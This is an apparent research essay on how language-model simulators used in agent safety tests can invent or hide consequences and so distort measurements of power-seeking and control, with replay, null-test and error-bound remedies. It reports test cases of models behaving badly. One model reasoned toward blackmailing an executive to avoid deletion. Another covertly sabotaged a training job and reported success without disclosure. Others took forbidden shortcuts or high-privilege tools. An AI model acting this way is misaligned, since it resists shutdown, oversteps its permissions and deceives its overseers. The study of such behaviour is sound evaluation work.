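Strange behaviour in a simulated test may come from the model noticing that the situation is artificial, rather than from the options the simulator offered. Researchers can count how often models mention that they might be in a test, but models may also notice without mentioning it. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the rate of such mentions as a lower bound on awareness. They treat models' ability to identify audits when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

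The usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test, so a simulated test would make them look safer than they are. In experiments that Hobbhahn (2025) described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a more mixed pattern in Gemini, using three tests in which models often behave badly. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one test, Gemini learned that an executive who was about to delete it was having an affair, and reasoned that blackmail was the "solution" to the puzzle. The researchers report an association and don't claim that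 the belief caused the behaviour. If it did, such tests can either overstate or understate misconduct in deployment, so their results give neither an upper nor a lower limit on it.

Real tools wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In one of the three tests, the model had to guess a secret number using unreliable hints. It had a real, working command line and could use it to open the file containing the answer, but the task still looked like a puzzle.

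Simulated tools can also add clues that the environment isn't real, though. Suppose the agent on the simulated server expects a refusal but reads "granted". It might conclude that the server is fake and try things it would never try on a real one. The simulator's mistake would then both give the agent new options and make it more willing to use them. This is a guess, as these studies didn't measure how the two effects combine.

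Some newer tests start from real conversations so that less has to be simulated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) begins with a recorded coding session and continues it as an audit. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keep the beginning of a real conversation and have the new model write the next response. A test that ends with that response doesn't need a simulator to write what happens next, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a request was granted or refused.

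## How could invented consequences make an agent look option-seeking?

Nobody appears to have traced a simulator's mistake all the way to a false finding that an agent seeks options, so this section is mainly an argument built on an invented example with invented numbers. It cites measured results only where they support a step.

An agent writes a monthly report for a company from a shared folder that holds everything it needs. It can also ask for access to all the company's files. It asks in 20 of 100 runs and writes the report without asking in the other 80. The evaluators use a language-model simulator that grants 90% of such requests, while the company's real system would grant 5%.

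The choice between asking and waiting is a Z-channel, like the request on the simulated server, so the same formula gives its capacity.

| Score | Simulator | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent asks | 20 | 20 |
| Expected runs in which it gains access | 18 | 1 |
| Capacity of the choice to ask or wait | 0.76 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Effective empowerment, asking in 20% of runs | 0.59 bits | 0.02 bits |

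The first row is the same in both columns because the agent decides to ask before it gets the answer. This assumes the agent has seen the same things up to that point. Every score that depends on the answer changes.

Even a count of requests is reliable only if it includes just the first request in each run. Suppose the agent repeats every refused request four times and always gets the same answer. It makes 96 requests on the real system but only 28 in the simulator, so the simulator makes it look less persistent.

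A simulator's answers could mislead evaluators about option-seeking in four ways. Evaluators may count what the agent got instead of what it tried to get. A false answer may put the agent in situations it would never have faced otherwise. The simulator may describe options only on the path the agent takes. The agent and the simulator may also be wrong about the world in the same ways.

### Counting what the agent got

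An evaluator measuring how often the agent gained access beyond its task would report 18% instead of 1%. The ranking of different agents might still be correct if the simulator treated them all alike, but the simulator's answers may depend on how a request is worded. Suppose a second agent asks in 40 runs, but so bluntly that the simulator grants only 30% of its requests. It gains access in 12 runs, compared with 18 for the first agent. By this measure, the first agent looks more eager for access, although the second asks twice as often.

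Some tests count results. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks in executable environments, each with an approved route and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. The transfer counts against the agent only if it succeeds. Code determined whether the transfer succeeded, so the result was real within the sandbox. If a language model had played the finance system, the score would have directly depended on how readily that model approved transfers.

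### Situations the agent would never have faced

Counting attempts removes only part of the problem, because when the simulator wrongly grants access, it changes what the agent can attempt next. Suppose the agent opens the salary files half of the time when it has company-wide access. It would then open them in 9 runs in the simulator, but in an average of 0.5 runs on the real system. A score based on attempts would include all 9, since the agent did try to open the files.

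On the real system, as in the simulator, the agent opens the salary files half of the time when it has access. That may be worrying, but evaluators need the true grant rate to work out how often the agent would open them. The error in estimated control also grows, as it did with the eight administrator commands. If access offers eight actions with different results, the capacity is 2.72 bits in the simulator. On the real system, the agent's actions carry the most information if it asks for access every time, which gives 5% of log₂ 8, or 0.15 bits.

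A simulator that wrongly refuses an approved action can also lead an agent to attempt a forbidden one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran every task with the approved route open and with it blocked, three times each per model. The agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved route was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. In versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5% if it did not. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

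Those blocks were deliberate and could be bypassed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. But language-model simulators also refuse valid calls by mistake, as they did with the wildlife sightings. An agent may look for a way around such a refusal and so appear to seek extra powers, when the real system would have let it finish the task normally.

### Options that exist only on the chosen path

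Showing that an agent prefers to keep its options open requires comparing the path it took with one it turned down, but a language-model simulator normally generates only the path taken.

Suppose an agent can open either of two archives. Both actually hold eight folders, either would do for the task, and the agent picks one at random. The simulator lists eight folders in the archive the agent opens and writes nothing about the other. An evaluator who counts options in the transcript finds eight on the chosen path and none on the rejected one. If the agent does this 100 times, the count is the same every time, so an agent that chooses at random seems always to prefer the path with more options.

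This error can occur without a false grant or any eagerness on the agent's part. In an executable environment, both archives exist before the agent chooses, and anyone can inspect the one it left closed. A simulated archive may have no contents until somebody asks for them. If an evaluator asks about the unopened archive afterwards, the simulator's answer may be influenced by the story so far, in which the archive the agent opened is the one that matters.

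### When the agent and the simulator make the same mistake

Suppose there are 100 ways to ask for access, using different forms, contacts and reasons, and the real system refuses them all. The simulator wrongly accepts five of them, so it is right about the other 95%. An agent that picked one at random would get access 5% of the time in the simulator.

Suppose the agent learned from much the same text as the simulator and expects exactly those five ways to work. Whenever it asks, it uses one of them, and the simulator predicts success every time. The simulator would be 95% accurate on randomly chosen requests, but every prediction it gives this agent is false. A planner can produce a similar result by searching for a model's errors, but this agent does so without searching.

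The record of a run is especially persuasive when the agent and the simulator share a mistaken belief. The agent might reason that mentioning an audit will open the files, mention an audit, and receive the files. A reader sees the agent plan to gain access and then succeed. The real system would have refused, exposing the agent's mistake, and the agent might have gone back to the report. The risk is probably greatest when one model plays both agent and simulator, or when a copy of the tested model chooses among the simulator's draft replies, as in the method of Ahlqvist and colleagues. How often agents and simulators share such beliefs is unknown.

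### The agent still asked

Even so, the agent did ask. An evaluator has good reason to worry when an agent seeks control it wrongly believes it can have, because the attempt shows an interest in control and a later attempt may succeed.

This objection is right about the agent's requests for access. The table below divides the 100 runs by whether the agent asked for access and whether a request would have been granted, assuming the same grant rate in the runs where it did not ask.

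| | Control was real | Control was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sought control | 1 run (simulator: 18) | 19 runs (simulator: 2) |
| Agent did not seek control | 4 runs (simulator: 72) | 76 runs (simulator: 8) |

The simulator's false grants move runs from the right-hand column to the left, so all four cells can be wrong. The row totals are still 20 and 80, because false grants don't move runs between rows. A count of first requests uses only the row totals, so the objection holds for that count.

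Besides making an agent that asks for access look powerful, the simulator's false grants have a less obvious effect: they make an agent that doesn't ask look restrained. In the bottom row, someone who trusts the simulator would think the agent passed up available access in 72 runs, when access was really available in only 4 of them.

The rows become unreliable once a run continues past a false answer, since later attempts may depend on that answer. They are also wrong if an evaluator infers option-seeking from options that the simulator wrote only on the path the agent chose. A request counts as option-seeking only if the agent asked for more than it thought its task required. For example, the office agent might have believed that the shared folder was incomplete, and access was part of the assigned work in the WebArena login experiment.

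An agent acting on false beliefs can look power-seeking even when real code runs every command. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models carried out 2,800 system-administration tasks in a Linux sandbox. A judge model flagged 51 of them as power-seeking, and human reviewers overturned 11 of those flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate after correction, 5.6%. It could see the names of later tasks in a queue, and after finishing one task it sometimes started the next without being told to, guessing from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of the flagged behaviour to hallucination or lack of ability. They did not score hallucination separately, but they expect that doing so would have lowered Gemini's rate.

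Unassigned work on a live server can do harm whatever the reason for it, so an operator would want to know about this behaviour. But the behaviour is weak evidence that the model values extra options. The confusion in that test came from Gemini itself. A simulator could add to such confusion by writing, for instance, that the agent now has permission to continue.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) try to separate ordinary mistakes from a model's pursuit of its own goal by looking at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, and what it did in similar runs. In one of their Petri simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company. It reasoned that if it cancelled the training job, the team would restart it. It then planted a file of zeros for the job to load in place of the approved data. The simulated job accepted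 the file, and Gemini reported a successful run without mentioning what it had done.

The same distinction applies to sabotage, though sabotage is not option-seeking. Gemini planned the sabotage and planted the file before the simulated job ran, so those acts would count even if a real job had rejected the file. The misleading report came afterwards. If the job had stopped with an error, Gemini might have admitted the sabotage, tried again or given up, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

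What an attempt reveals about an agent's disposition also depends on whether the agent thought the situation was real. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion mattered.

### How a simulator can hide option-seeking

With the two grant rates reversed, the simulator grants 5% of requests and the real system 90%. The agent still asks in 20 runs, but in the simulator it gains access in only 1 instead of 18, and opens the salary files in an average of 0.5 instead of 9. Someone scoring results would call this agent nearly harmless, while someone scoring attempts would see the 20 requests but learn almost nothing about what the agent does with access.

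A simulator can also make different actions lead to the same result. If it returns "done" for each of the eight actions that become possible with access, and records the same state after all of them, the capacity at a 90% grant rate falls from 2.72 bits to 0.76. An agent that picks the action that gives the most lasting control then gets the same result as one that picks at random.

A simulator may also report a gain without recording it in the state. When Liu and colleagues tested a one-time-password call, four of the seven models failed to update the field that marks the verification, but three of those four still wrote the correct reply. In a longer simulation that relied on the predicted state, the agent could read that it had passed the check and then be locked out. An evaluator who looked only at the final state would conclude that the agent had gained nothing.

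Liu and colleagues warn that these errors can build up unnoticed because the replies look right. GLM-5 wrote the correct reply to 90% of calls with five changes but predicted the state correctly for only 2%. Language models that simulate software leave out effects more often than they invent them, so tests with simulated tools may hide real gains at least as often as they show false ones. Nobody has measured either in a test of option-seeking.

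### What published tests count

Besides the tests by Azarm, Wiedermann-Möller, Lynch and their colleagues, at least five other tests are relevant to power-seeking. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games with annotated choices. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) and *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) both offer agents a choice between ordinary tools and riskier ones. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents covertly pursue goals such as self-preservation or influence. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) has a judge model rate written answers to questions about imagined situations.

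| Test | What responds to the agent | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* | Nothing | Stated intentions, from 0 to 1 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Scripted replies | Attempts: any call to the forbidden tool |
| Yang and colleagues | Scripted replies | Attempts: any use of a high-privilege tool while a sufficient ordinary one remains untried |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Fixed game text | Results: the power ratings of the scenes reached |
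| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Running code | A mixture: some shortcuts count only if they succeed |
| Azarm and colleagues | Running code | A judge's reading of commands and reasoning, with intent placed above success |
| Ruan and colleagues | Simulated tool outputs | A judge's reading of reasoning and actions, with the outputs in view |
| Lynch and colleagues | Petri's auditor model | A judge's category for the whole run |

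None of these tests measures how far a simulator's invented consequences raise or lower a power-seeking score.

The two tests with scripted tools avoid part of the problem. In PropensityBench, a run ends as soon as the agent calls the forbidden tool, so no invented result of that call can affect the score. The script still influences the agent's choice, because the safe tool always returns an error, whereas on a real system somebody might have repaired it. The agent has to either give up on the task or break the rules, while messages increasingly pressure it to finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% under these conditions.

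The test by Yang and colleagues is the closest published case to the office example. In one scenario, an agent must enrol a student in a course. The ordinary enrolment tool returns a message that the service is briefly unavailable, and the agent switches to an administrator's tool that overrides the usual checks. The script makes every ordinary tool fail on its first call and every high-privilege tool succeed at once. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only 5 of 544 scenarios. It chose one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 more after trying two. Most of its score therefore depends on the scripted failures, and a simulator that invented such failures could also raise an agent's score.

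A power score based on results can rise even if the agent has no preference for power. MACHIAVELLI adds up annotators' ratings for physical energy, money, effects on well-being and social influence over every scene an agent reaches, then averages the totals over several playthroughs. Mujtaba and colleagues trained an agent only to win points, and its power score was 164, compared with 100 for random play. In these games, an agent pursuing points evidently reaches scenes that involve more power.

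Attempts can also be hard to detect. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, software flagged two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had followed the approved route, apparently because commands that only read files contained a word associated with writing. The judges in SysAdmin could instead miss attempts, because Azarm and colleagues tuned them to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice.

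The two tests at the bottom of the table are the most exposed to invented consequences because the judge reads a record that includes simulated results. SchemeArena's method of choosing scenarios may add to the problem. Ruan and colleagues ran each candidate scenario with four models and kept it only if a judge found scheming in at least one run. If each run independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm caused by simulator mistakes, a scenario that provoked no real scheming would still have a 34% chance of being kept.

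The agents in those selection runs also had a long-term goal and a hint encouraging them to pursue it, so their behaviour did not show a preference of their own. The finished benchmark can remove both the goal and the hint. Even then, agents could turn to misconduct because the honest route is blocked, and human reviewers gave the scenarios only 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could solve the task.

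## How can real control be told from invented control?

An evaluator who measures three bits of control in a simulator can check that figure most reliably by running actions in an executable environment. The weakest checks only compare a model's predictions with each other.

### Replaying actions, including the ones the agent didn't take

Replaying an agent's actions in a sandboxed copy of the real system directly exposes consequences that the simulator invented. If the simulated server grants a request that the sandboxed copy refuses, the simulator was wrong. But replay tests only the actions the agent took, while empowerment depends on all the actions it could have taken.

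*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a model is wrong only about actions the agent never takes. In the real environment, action 0 always leads to a bad state, action 1 leads to a good state with some fixed probability, and action 2 always leads to the good state. The model predicts the bad state for all three. The agent compares only actions 0 and 1, finds no difference, and takes action 0 every time, ending up in the bad state as predicted.

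This record would look the same whatever action 1's real chance of success. Zhu and colleagues use this to prove that the record, however long, can't show how much of the agent's loss comes from its narrow search and how much comes from the model. The record can't show how much control the agent has either. The agent really has 1 bit of control, because actions 0 and 2 reliably lead to different states, but it has 0 bits in the model. Suppose instead that all three actions really lead to the bad state, and the model wrongly predicts the good state for action 2. The agent still takes action 0 every time and the model's record is still perfect, but the model contains 1 bit of false control.

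Trying the untried actions shows whether control is real or invented. Zhu and colleagues built 400 paired cases that shared a model and a record but differed in one untried action. They attributed the loss correctly 50.25% of the time from the record alone, which is no better than guessing, and every time after targeted trials.

Evaluators can't test every action sequence, since eight commands over five steps already make 32,768. In the earlier example, where a server refuses 100 commands and the simulator wrongly accepts one, a random sample of 20 commands has only a 20% chance of including the mistake. But the empowerment calculation puts half of its probability on that one command, so an evaluator who replays the actions with the most weight will find the error at once. This method finds only false control, so evaluators also need a random sample of the other actions to find real control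 that is missing from the simulator.

They should compare the effects of actions as well as the resulting states. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, start a world model and a physics simulator from the same state, change the action slightly, and calculate

error = ‖predicted difference − true difference‖ / ‖true difference‖

Researchers retrained the part of a world model that predicts the next state, using either an expert's actions or similar data with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise was better at predicting the effect of a changed action, by about 16% in a cube-pushing task and about 48% in a peg-insertion task. A low error in predicted states can therefore hide mistakes about what actions do.

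The formula divides by the true difference, so it is undefined when two actions have the same true result. To measure spurious action effects, evaluators have to report the predicted difference itself. The method also needs exact resets to the same state, which limits it to simulation for now.

A replay can fail even if the model has learned the environment correctly. For example, if a model takes distances in metres but is given centimetres, the mismatch in units will make its prediction wrong. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) describes a method that infers a navigation model's conventions from recorded data. If several conventions fit the data equally well but would convert an action differently, the method leaves that action unconverted.

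### Actions that should make no difference

Evaluators who can't run the real environment can still test a simulator with actions they know to be equivalent. They might give it eight phrasings of "wait", or eight commands that the server refuses according to its documentation, and estimate the agent's control over the result. The true value is 0 bits, so any estimate above that is error.

Some of the error will come from having too few samples. To measure that part, the evaluator can shuffle the labels, so that each reply goes with a randomly chosen phrasing, and calculate the estimate again. Suppose each of the eight phrasings has its own fixed reply and the evaluator runs each ten times. The estimate is 3 bits and falls to about 0.44 after shuffling, so the replies do depend on the phrasing. If every reply instead contains a new random name, the estimate is also 3 bits but stays at 3 after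 shuffling, so it gives no evidence that the replies depend on the phrasing. The bias formula failed to show this in the same situation.

The result of a null test can't simply be subtracted from the main estimate to correct it. Suppose an agent has eight ways to wait, which all have the same effect, and eight other commands, each with a different effect. It can reach nine real outcomes, or 3.17 bits. If the simulator invents a separate outcome for each way of waiting, the agent appears to reach 16, or 4 bits. A null test on the eight ways of waiting gives 3 bits of error, but the main estimate is only 0.83 bits too high.

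Null tests on recorded data are harder. Researchers often replace or shuffle the recorded actions and check whether a model's predictions get worse. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, show that predictions can get worse even if the actions do nothing. For example, a lamp might stay on or off for hours at a time, shining on cells that respond only to the light they received an hour ago. A model that sees just the last ten minutes can use the lamp's next setting as a clue to its earlier one. If a researcher replaces that next setting, the predictions get worse, even though the setting has no effect on the cells at the time being predicted.

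In simulations with no real effect, such tests falsely reported an effect in up to 249 of 256 repetitions with 12 experimental units, and in all 256 with 512 units. A better model makes this error more likely because it learns the clue better.

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy that works when a known random procedure chose the actions. The tester draws alternative actions from that procedure, using the same information it used to choose the real ones, and checks whether the model predicts the outcome better with the real actions. The alternatives contain the same clues about the past, so those clues no longer give the real actions a false advantage. Across three studies of published world models, this approach gave 14 false alarms in 26,664 tests. To use it on an agent's logs, evaluators would have to randomise some actions themselves or know the probability of each choice. It tests whether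 real outcomes depend on actions, but not whether a simulator exaggerates that dependence.

A test can also find no effect because it is too weak. In three Atari games, the simplest version of the method summed the model's scores for all the pixels. It missed all 96 cases in which the actions really moved something, because small errors shared by many pixels accumulated. A version that averaged over several ways of scaling down the total detected all 96. A test can also find no effect because the environment damps it or the observations don't show it (*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, 2026). Evaluators should therefore also test at least one pair of actions known to have visibly different results.

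### Why "do nothing" is an awkward baseline

A natural way to measure an action's effect is to compare it with doing nothing. *DWM* (2026), a method for training world models, defines the world's own effect as the change that would still happen if the agent's action were zero, and attributes the rest to the action. On a server, a backup may finish while the agent waits, so a simulator that changes the state after "wait" isn't necessarily wrong. It is wrong if it predicts a different change after "wait" than after a command that the server ignores, because neither action affects the server.

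But doing nothing can also have consequences. *Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) gives the example of an agent standing near a bomb. Suppose the agent can stay or move in four directions, and it loses 10 health points if it stays or moves left. With "stay" as the baseline, moving left appears to have no effect on its health, because the agent would have lost the same amount by staying.

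Corcoll and colleagues instead compare each action with the average result of all the available actions. Here the average loss is 4 points, so the method attributes a loss of 6 points each to staying and moving left, and a saving of 4 to each of the three safe moves. This seems more sensible, but the results depend on how we list the actions. If the agent had ten duplicate "stay" actions, the average loss would rise to 8, and the method would attribute a loss of only 2 to each losing action. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, since extra actions that lead to the same state add nothing to it.

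They also reject a looser definition, under which an agent controls an effect whenever some other action would have changed it. An agent standing next to a box would then control the box all the time, even while doing nothing. This definition fits empowerment, which is supposed to measure what an agent could do, but it poorly describes what the agent did, which is closer to what matters for blame.

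### Letting code decide what happened

Developers can prevent many invented effects by having code store the state and apply the rules, while the language model only writes the reply. The eight phrasings of "wait" may still get eight different replies, but they all leave the stored state unchanged, so an evaluator who counts stored states will find 0 bits of control.

Describing the state in a prompt does not ensure that a language model will simulate it correctly. In *OccuBench* (2026), a set of simulated workplace tasks, each simulation begins with a structured record of the state, but the language model must then track changes through the conversation. The prompt may include the rule that remaining inventory falls after each booking, but no code enforces it. A model can also make mistakes about a state given in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called a task already complete even though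 Liu and colleagues had put the full state in the prompt.

Trace2Env, built by Long and colleagues, is an intermediate case because code checks the changes its language model proposes. The system treats a missing entry as unknown rather than absent, so the model can still invent things, such as a file that nobody created.

Full control by code takes more work because somebody has to write the rules, and a wrong rule will give the agent false control whenever that rule applies. The language model's wording can also mislead the agent. If the code refuses a request but the language model writes that it succeeded, the stored state is right, but the agent's next actions may make no sense. As a safeguard, the code could return a short status, such as "refused", and developers could discard any reply that contradicts it.

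### When predictions agree with each other

If several models, or several predictions from one model, give different results for the same action, at least one of them must be unreliable. This check can be run without the real environment, so developers often build it into planning and training. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made the idea popular. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's prediction is uncertain, and MOReL treats a very uncertain action as if it ended the task with a low reward.

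An evaluator could adapt MOReL's rule to empowerment by sending all uncertain actions to one end state. This would remove most of the false control that a planner gains by choosing among uncertain outcomes. But the evaluator would have to exclude the end state when counting the outcomes the agent can reach. Otherwise, an agent with one action that certainly does nothing and another that the model is unsure about would appear to have 1 bit of control.

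Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, use a similar penalty to train robots inside a video model. They trained a detector to estimate how far a predicted clip departs from reality, and reduce the reward accordingly:

adjusted reward = (1 − α × hallucination score) × reward

On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector scored a randomly chosen hallucinated clip above a randomly chosen non-hallucinated one 94% of the time. A measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, so good-looking clips were no less likely to be hallucinated.

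After training, the robot succeeded in 63.7% of simulated tasks, compared with 60.9% for the best competing method. With the penalty set at α = 0.3, the detector raised success by 8.0 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third, where a stronger penalty worked better. At this setting, a success with the highest possible hallucination score keeps 70% of its reward, so the robot still gains from exploiting the model's errors.

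Agreement between predictions also doesn't reveal errors they share. For example, several simulators trained on the same administrators' records might all wrongly predict that a request for more rights will succeed.

In *IMPLY*, Mehta and Baviskar (2026) demonstrate the problem using a puck that strikes a box of unknown mass and friction. They ask a model how far the box will slide at five speeds, then look for a single mass and friction that fit all five predictions. If none fits well, the predictions contradict each other.

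One of Mehta and Baviskar's test models ignores the box and always predicts the typical distance for each speed. Its predictions are wrong for most boxes but fully consistent with one another, because they all describe the same typical box. Its inconsistency score was 0.006, compared with 0.005 for a model with the correct physics. Mehta and Baviskar then required that the same mass and friction also explain two real pushes of the box. The first model's score rose to 0.165, while the correct model's rose only to 0.006. With the real pushes included, the score separated the models perfectly (an AUROC of 1.00, up from 0.70).

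The same thing happened with a learned model, V-JEPA 2-AC. Mehta and Baviskar gave it examples of pushes on either the right box or a different one. Consistency alone favoured the predictions based on the right box for 52% of boxes, close to chance, while the check against real pushes favoured them for 73%.

If the box is stuck to the table, a model that ignores the box still predicts five distances for five speeds, so the agent appears to have log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of control over where the box ends up. The model's predictions agree with each other, and only a real push reveals that the true value is 0 bits. Mehta and Baviskar's method also needs a physics simulator that can work backwards from a distance to mass and friction, and no equivalent exists for most software or social situations.

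### Matching behaviour and correcting scores

Developers can also train a simulator so that agents behave in it as they would in reality. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, argue that matching the text of real pages is the wrong goal. If a simulated shop page reproduces everything except the product the agent needs, the agent will fail. Such pages scored 0.96 out of 1 on a common measure of word overlap, while pages that kept the right product but lost irrelevant ones scored only 0.80.

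One method takes a recorded situation and the agent's next action. A separate language model estimates how likely that action is after the real page and after the simulated one. Training rewards the simulator for making the two likelihoods equal, so it loses reward if its page makes the action more or less likely than the real page does.

In TextWorld, this training made the simulator less likely to overrate weak agents. Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the 200 real games but appeared to solve 42.5% of them in the original simulator and 9.5% in the newly trained one. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of games solved only in the simulator fell from 34.5% to 17.0%. The training made little difference for Qwen3-32B, which still succeeded in 99.5% of simulated games. Only 52.0% of its attempts worked on replay, compared with 49.0% before. Huang and colleagues recommend replay as the definitive check.

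The method has a more basic weakness for estimating control, because two pages can make the same next action equally likely and still offer different options. If a simulator adds a link to other people's files, and the recorded agent would have ignored it, training would do little to remove the link. The agent's behaviour would still match the recording, but the simulator would overstate what the agent could control.

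A remedy that takes fewer resources is to run a few attempts for real and use the results to correct the rest. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that run machine-learning experiments. A language model predicted the score of each attempt, and the researchers also ran the experiments for about 10% of the groups of attempts. They fitted a curve from predicted to real scores, updated it throughout training, and gave the real scores more weight when the predictions were noisy. With this correction, their larger agent reached an average percentile of 21.6 on competitions held out from training. It reached 16.1 with uncorrected predictions and 18.8 with real scores alone. Using only real scores took more than three times as much computing.

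Correcting a simulator's scores does not correct its predictions of what each action does. In the office example, the simulator grants 18 of 20 requests, while the real system would grant about one. A few real runs might bring the estimated success rate down to 5%, but they would not show which request would succeed. Checking 10% of the requests would not establish the rate either, because that is only two requests, and both would fail 90% of the time. If each request has an independent chance of success, an evaluator needs 59 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

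### How large can the error be?

If evaluators know how accurate a simulator is for every action, they can limit the error in the empowerment calculated from it. They need to measure accuracy by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.05, the probability of any event in the simulator is within 5 percentage points of its real probability.

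Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and the total variation between the real and simulated outcomes is at most e for every action, where e is no more than 1 − 1/N. Then

error in capacity ≤ 2 × (e log₂(N − 1) + h(e))

where h(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. The limit follows from a standard result about entropy:

1. Call the real outcome X and the simulated one Y. It is always possible to draw the two together so that they differ with a probability of at most e.
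2. Someone who knows Y needs at most h(e) bits to learn whether X differs from it. If it does, they need at most log₂(N − 1) more bits to learn which of the other outcomes X is. On average, the total is at most e log₂(N − 1) + h(e).
3. The entropy of X therefore exceeds that of Y by no more than this amount. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged, so the two entropies differ by no more than this amount.
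4. Mutual information is H(S′) − H(S′ | A). For any way of choosing actions, each of the two terms can be wrong by at most the amount in step 2, which gives the factor of 2. Since this is true for every way of choosing actions, it is also true for the one that gives the maximum.

With e = 0.05 and N = 1,024, the error is at most 2 × (0.50 + 0.29), or 1.57 bits, out of a possible 10. The actual error may be smaller. If 1,023 commands leave the real server unchanged, but each has a 5% chance in the simulator of producing a new state unique to that command, the false control is 0.05 × log₂ 1,023, or 0.50 bits.

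The limit on e has to hold for the worst action. In the earlier example of 100 refused commands, the simulator is wrong about only one, so its average total variation is 0.01. With two outcomes, putting that average into the formula would give a limit of 0.16 bits, but the real error is 1 bit.

Longer sequences make the limit weaker. If each step can add 1% of error, the total after ten steps can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With 1,024 outcomes, the limit is then 2.82 bits.

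Establishing e can also require many real runs. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how many real samples of each action are enough to guarantee a given total variation. For ten actions, 1,024 outcomes, e = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 143,000 runs of each action, even if the simulator matches the observed frequencies exactly. If the evaluator counts only two outcomes, such as whether the agent became an administrator, about 1,600 runs of each action are enough. In an environment without randomness, a single run of each action reveals its outcome, so replay takes far fewer runs than a statistical guarantee.

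### What an evaluator should report

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels of evidence for world models that test robots or vehicles:

- Level 0: the simulated world looks plausible.
- Level 1: different actions lead to different results.
- Level 2: developers state the situations and the number of steps for which the model is valid, and the simulator refuses cases outside those limits.
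- Level 3: evaluators can tell the simulator's failures from the agent's.
- Level 4: within the stated limits, results in the simulator predict results in reality.

Of two driving models tested on the lower levels, the one that produced better-looking video was worse at following actions. The paper presents the levels as a proposal and does not show that they are sufficient.

A simulator full of invented effects could easily reach level 1, since its results vary with the agent's actions. Level 4 asks for a correlation between simulated and real results, which can be high even when the simulator inflates every weak agent's success. A report on an agent's control should therefore also include the following:

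1. The starting state, the available actions, the number of steps and the rule for telling outcomes apart, including whether log entries and error messages count.
2. What produced each response (running code, a script or a language model), and where the state was stored.
3. The agent's first attempts to gain access, separately from anything it did after a simulated reply.
4. The control measured over actions that should all have the same effect, the same figure after shuffling, and the result for a pair of actions that should differ.
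5. Replay results for the actions the agent took, for the untaken actions that contribute most to the estimate, and for a random sample of the rest.
6. The estimates from the simulator and from the executable environment, side by side. If nobody ran a replay, the evaluator should describe the figure as control in the simulator, not as the agent's control.

The result for the simulated server described at the start might read: "The agent's measured control over two steps was 3.17 bits in the simulator and 0 bits on a sandboxed copy, not counting log entries and error messages. The agent asked for administrator rights without being told to. Everything it did after that came after the simulator granted the request, which the real server would have refused."
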